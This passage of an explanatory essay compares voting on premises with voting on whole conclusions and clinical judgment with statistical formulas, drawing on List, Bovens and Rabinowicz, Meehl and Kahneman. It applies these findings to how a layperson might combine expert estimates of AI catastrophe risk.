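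### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Committees face a similar choice when they vote. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* uses the example of a university committee that grants tenure, a permanent post, only to candidates who excel at both teaching and research.

| | Excellent teacher? | Excellent researcher? | Grant tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
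| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The candidate gets tenure if the committee votes on each requirement and derives the decision from the results (*premise-based* voting), but not if members vote directly on tenure (*conclusion-based* voting).

Now suppose the committee lets Member 1 decide about teaching and Member 2 about research. The candidate gets tenure even though both members oppose it, as with the builder and the economist. If the two swap subjects, she fails on both counts. Neither member has changed their opinion, so the result depends entirely on which member is treated as the expert on which subject.

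Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) found in *Democratic answers to complex questions* that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right decision for the right reasons. It is usually, but not always, better at reaching the right decision for any reason. A shorter version of the paper, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the formulas. The next table applies them to voters who judge each requirement correctly 60% of the time, when half of all candidates meet each requirement and meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the other.

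| | 3 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, voting on the parts | 71% | 98% |
| Right decision, voting on the whole | 73% | 75% |
| Right decision for the right reasons, voting on the parts | 42% | 96% |
| Right decision for the right reasons, voting on the whole | 30% | under 1% |

With three voters, voting on the whole question is slightly more accurate, but this is less impressive than it looks because only a quarter of these candidates deserve tenure, so a committee that refused everyone would be right 75% of the time. Voters who must be satisfied on two criteria often vote no, and that vote is often correct even when they have misjudged the candidate. With 101 voters, the committee refuses almost everyone.

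The same could happen with AI risk. A group that votes on whether all six of Carlsmith's premises are true will nearly always say no. If catastrophe is unlikely, the group will look wise even if its members understand none of the premises.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that Bovens and Rabinowicz made it too easy for premise-based voting to win when the test was being right for the right reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared it with a version of voting on the whole that could end without a clear result, and they counted that as a mistake. Premise-based voting still did better when Hartmann and Sprenger compared it with a rule that always gives a result, by choosing the complete set of answers that most voters support.

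People may also vote tactically. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) assumes that everyone wants the right decision and votes in whatever way makes it most likely. It proves that premise-based voting can then do at least as well as voting on the whole question in a group of any size, because people voting on the parts can always imitate a vote on the whole by answering yes to everything or no to everything. In large groups, the advantage almost always becomes very small.

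The 101-member committee shows how a vote on the whole question can be made to work. If the candidate deserves tenure, about 36% of members will honestly favor it. If she meets only one requirement, 24% will, and if she meets neither, 16% will. Support is highest when she deserves tenure, but it is below half in every case, so a majority vote would almost always reject her. If each member who would have voted no instead voted yes 28% of the time, the three figures would rise to 54%, 45% and 40%. Only the first is a majority, so a large enough committee would nearly always decide correctly.

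All of this research assumes that voters are equally well informed. Bovens and Rabinowicz give each voter the same chance of being right about each premise, and say that such assumptions can be relaxed "at the price of greater complexity". Hartmann and Sprenger make the same assumption to keep the calculations manageable. De Clippel and Eliaz draw every voter's information from the same distribution, which lets them focus on cases where all voters follow the same strategy. The assumption is reasonable for juries, but partial deference makes sense only because people are not equally informed about every part. The results therefore support judging by parts more than they support taking each part from a different expert.

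List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* considers a group that splits into teams of specialists, each of which studies and votes on one premise. The specialists become better at judging their premise, but fewer people vote on it, so their individual errors cancel out less well. With 50 people and two premises, specialists have to be only slightly better to make up for this. People who were right 52% of the time before specializing need to be right a little over 52.8% of the time, and people who were right 75% of the time need to reach about 83%.

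Builders probably have a larger advantage than that on questions about training. But List's teams have 25 members, and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. A layperson who asks one builder and one economist benefits from specialization but not from averaging. She should ask several people about each part, preferably not all from the same company.

### What an overall judgment can contain

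Voting on the overall question is sometimes better than voting on its parts, even when nobody reaches the right answer through mistaken reasoning. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines experts deciding whether a space shuttle is safe. They can often tell that something is wrong but not which component is at fault.

Suppose the shuttle has five components and one is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of noticing a problem, made up of a 20% chance of blaming the faulty component and a 10% chance of blaming each of the other four. In a large group, most experts will say the shuttle is unsafe. But if they vote on one component at a time, at least 80% will approve each of them, and the group will declare the shuttle safe.

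A builder may have seen enough odd behavior to suspect that a model is dangerous without being able to say whether the fault lies in its goals, its training data or the company's tests. If asked about each separately, she might give a reassuring answer every time. The nurses Kahneman and Klein describe also recognized sick babies before they could explain how. Her suspicion deserves attention if it concerns systems like those she has worked with, but much less if it concerns the fate of humanity, on which she has had no feedback.

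An overall judgment can also reflect links between parts, which are easy to lose when different people assess each part. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) has an example with two panels, one of experts on how food poisoning arises and the other of experts on quality control. Suppose they are assessing a factory that is equally likely to be well or badly run. In a well-run factory, 2% of batches are contaminated and inspectors miss 10% of those. In a badly run one, 10% are contaminated and inspectors miss 50% of those.

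The first panel reports an average of 6% and the second an average of 30%, which multiply to 1.8%. The correct figure is higher:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2.6%

Neither panel made a mistake, but nobody asked either of them whether dirty factories also tend to have careless inspectors. Someone who had worked in many factories might have come closer to 2.6% with a direct guess. The better solution is to ask the second panel how often inspectors miss contamination *when there is some*. The answer is 43%. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) sets up the general method this way, with each panel giving probabilities for its own domain under stated assumptions about the wider system.

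An overall judgment may also include a route to catastrophe that isn't on the list. If a real builder answered 90% and 5%, which multiply to 4.5%, but put the whole risk at 12%, the other 7.5 percentage points might come from slow progress combined with misuse.

A builder's overall judgment may include things not worth keeping, such as the mood at her company, a wish to seem reasonable, or a story she heard at lunch. *Coherent Frameworks* accepts that a combined system may leave out some of what panel members believe, because evidence that convinces an expert can be anecdotal or come from a badly designed experiment. That seems right for a public decision that others have to be able to check, but a layperson forming her own view can be less strict.

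### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared judging a case as a whole with judging it by parts for more than seventy years. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as which prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially better in at most 16% of the studies.

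Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study is the most relevant to partial deference. Doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' own ratings of the features did. So the doctors had noticed useful information but failed to combine it well.

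The formula can be simple. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant scores with equal weights often works well. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of the applicants' scores correlated with the professors' ratings at 0.48.

This is the best evidence that people should give their judgments in pieces and let a rule combine them, but it applies only partly to AI risk. Researchers knew how the patients and students had fared, so they could tell which features were worth rating, but nobody can check a list of premises against past AI catastrophes. Dawes's rules also add ratings, which limits the effect of any one error. If someone rates an applicant on six ten-point scales and gets one rating wrong by three points, the total is off by three points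 out of 60. But the probabilities of premises are multiplied, so giving one premise 5% when it should get 50% makes the product ten times too low.

Meehl himself described when a person should overrule the formula. If it gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the 90%. A builder who knows about an unpublished test result may have a similar reason to overrule a formula. But people tend to see too many exceptions, and these often make their predictions worse. It seems fair to ask the builder what fact her exception is based on, and to give little weight to one she can't describe at all.

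Kahneman found a way to use both kinds of judgment in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for assessing recruits. Interviewers had to score six traits one at a time. Because they disliked working so mechanically, he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the closed-eyes rating did just as well as the sum. Intuition was useful, but only after the interviewers had considered each trait separately.

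### Comparing the two kinds of answer

A layperson can collect both kinds of answer and use the differences between them to find out what the experts disagree about.

1. Write down what each event means and by when it must happen, and give every expert the same text.
2. Ask each expert for the probability of the whole claim, then for every part, then for the whole claim again. The first answer shows what they thought before seeing the list, and the last benefits from having considered the parts.
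3. For every part, ask what the answer rests on. "I run these tests" and "I read it somewhere" call for different amounts of trust.
4. Ask what else could lead to the same outcome, and add any serious answer to the list.
5. Calculate each expert's own product and the total that takes each part from the expert who knows most about it.
6. If that total differs a lot from the experts' own, replace one number at a time to see which causes the gap. Then show each expert the other's number and the reasons for it.

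In the example, replacing the builder's 5% with the economist's 50% accounts for the whole difference between her 4.5% and the mixed 45%. So the layperson shows her the 50% and asks whether she accepts it. If she says she had assumed governments would cope, the layperson can drop her 5%. If she says her company's safeguards have stopped every dangerous model so far, she has evidence from her own work, and the economist should see it before he repeats his 50%. He also has to explain his 10% for rapid progress. His explanation would reveal his assumption about regulators, and the layperson could then split the question and arrive at 9%.

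Experts who talk to each other may start to agree for social reasons, so she should record their separate answers first. If she can't reach them and has only their published numbers, she has to judge for herself how likely it is that each was guessing outside their own field. If she gives that a 30% chance, and otherwise believes the story about regulation, her estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 9%, or about 20%. Neither expert would accept that figure either, but she can say which assumption it depends on and what would change it.
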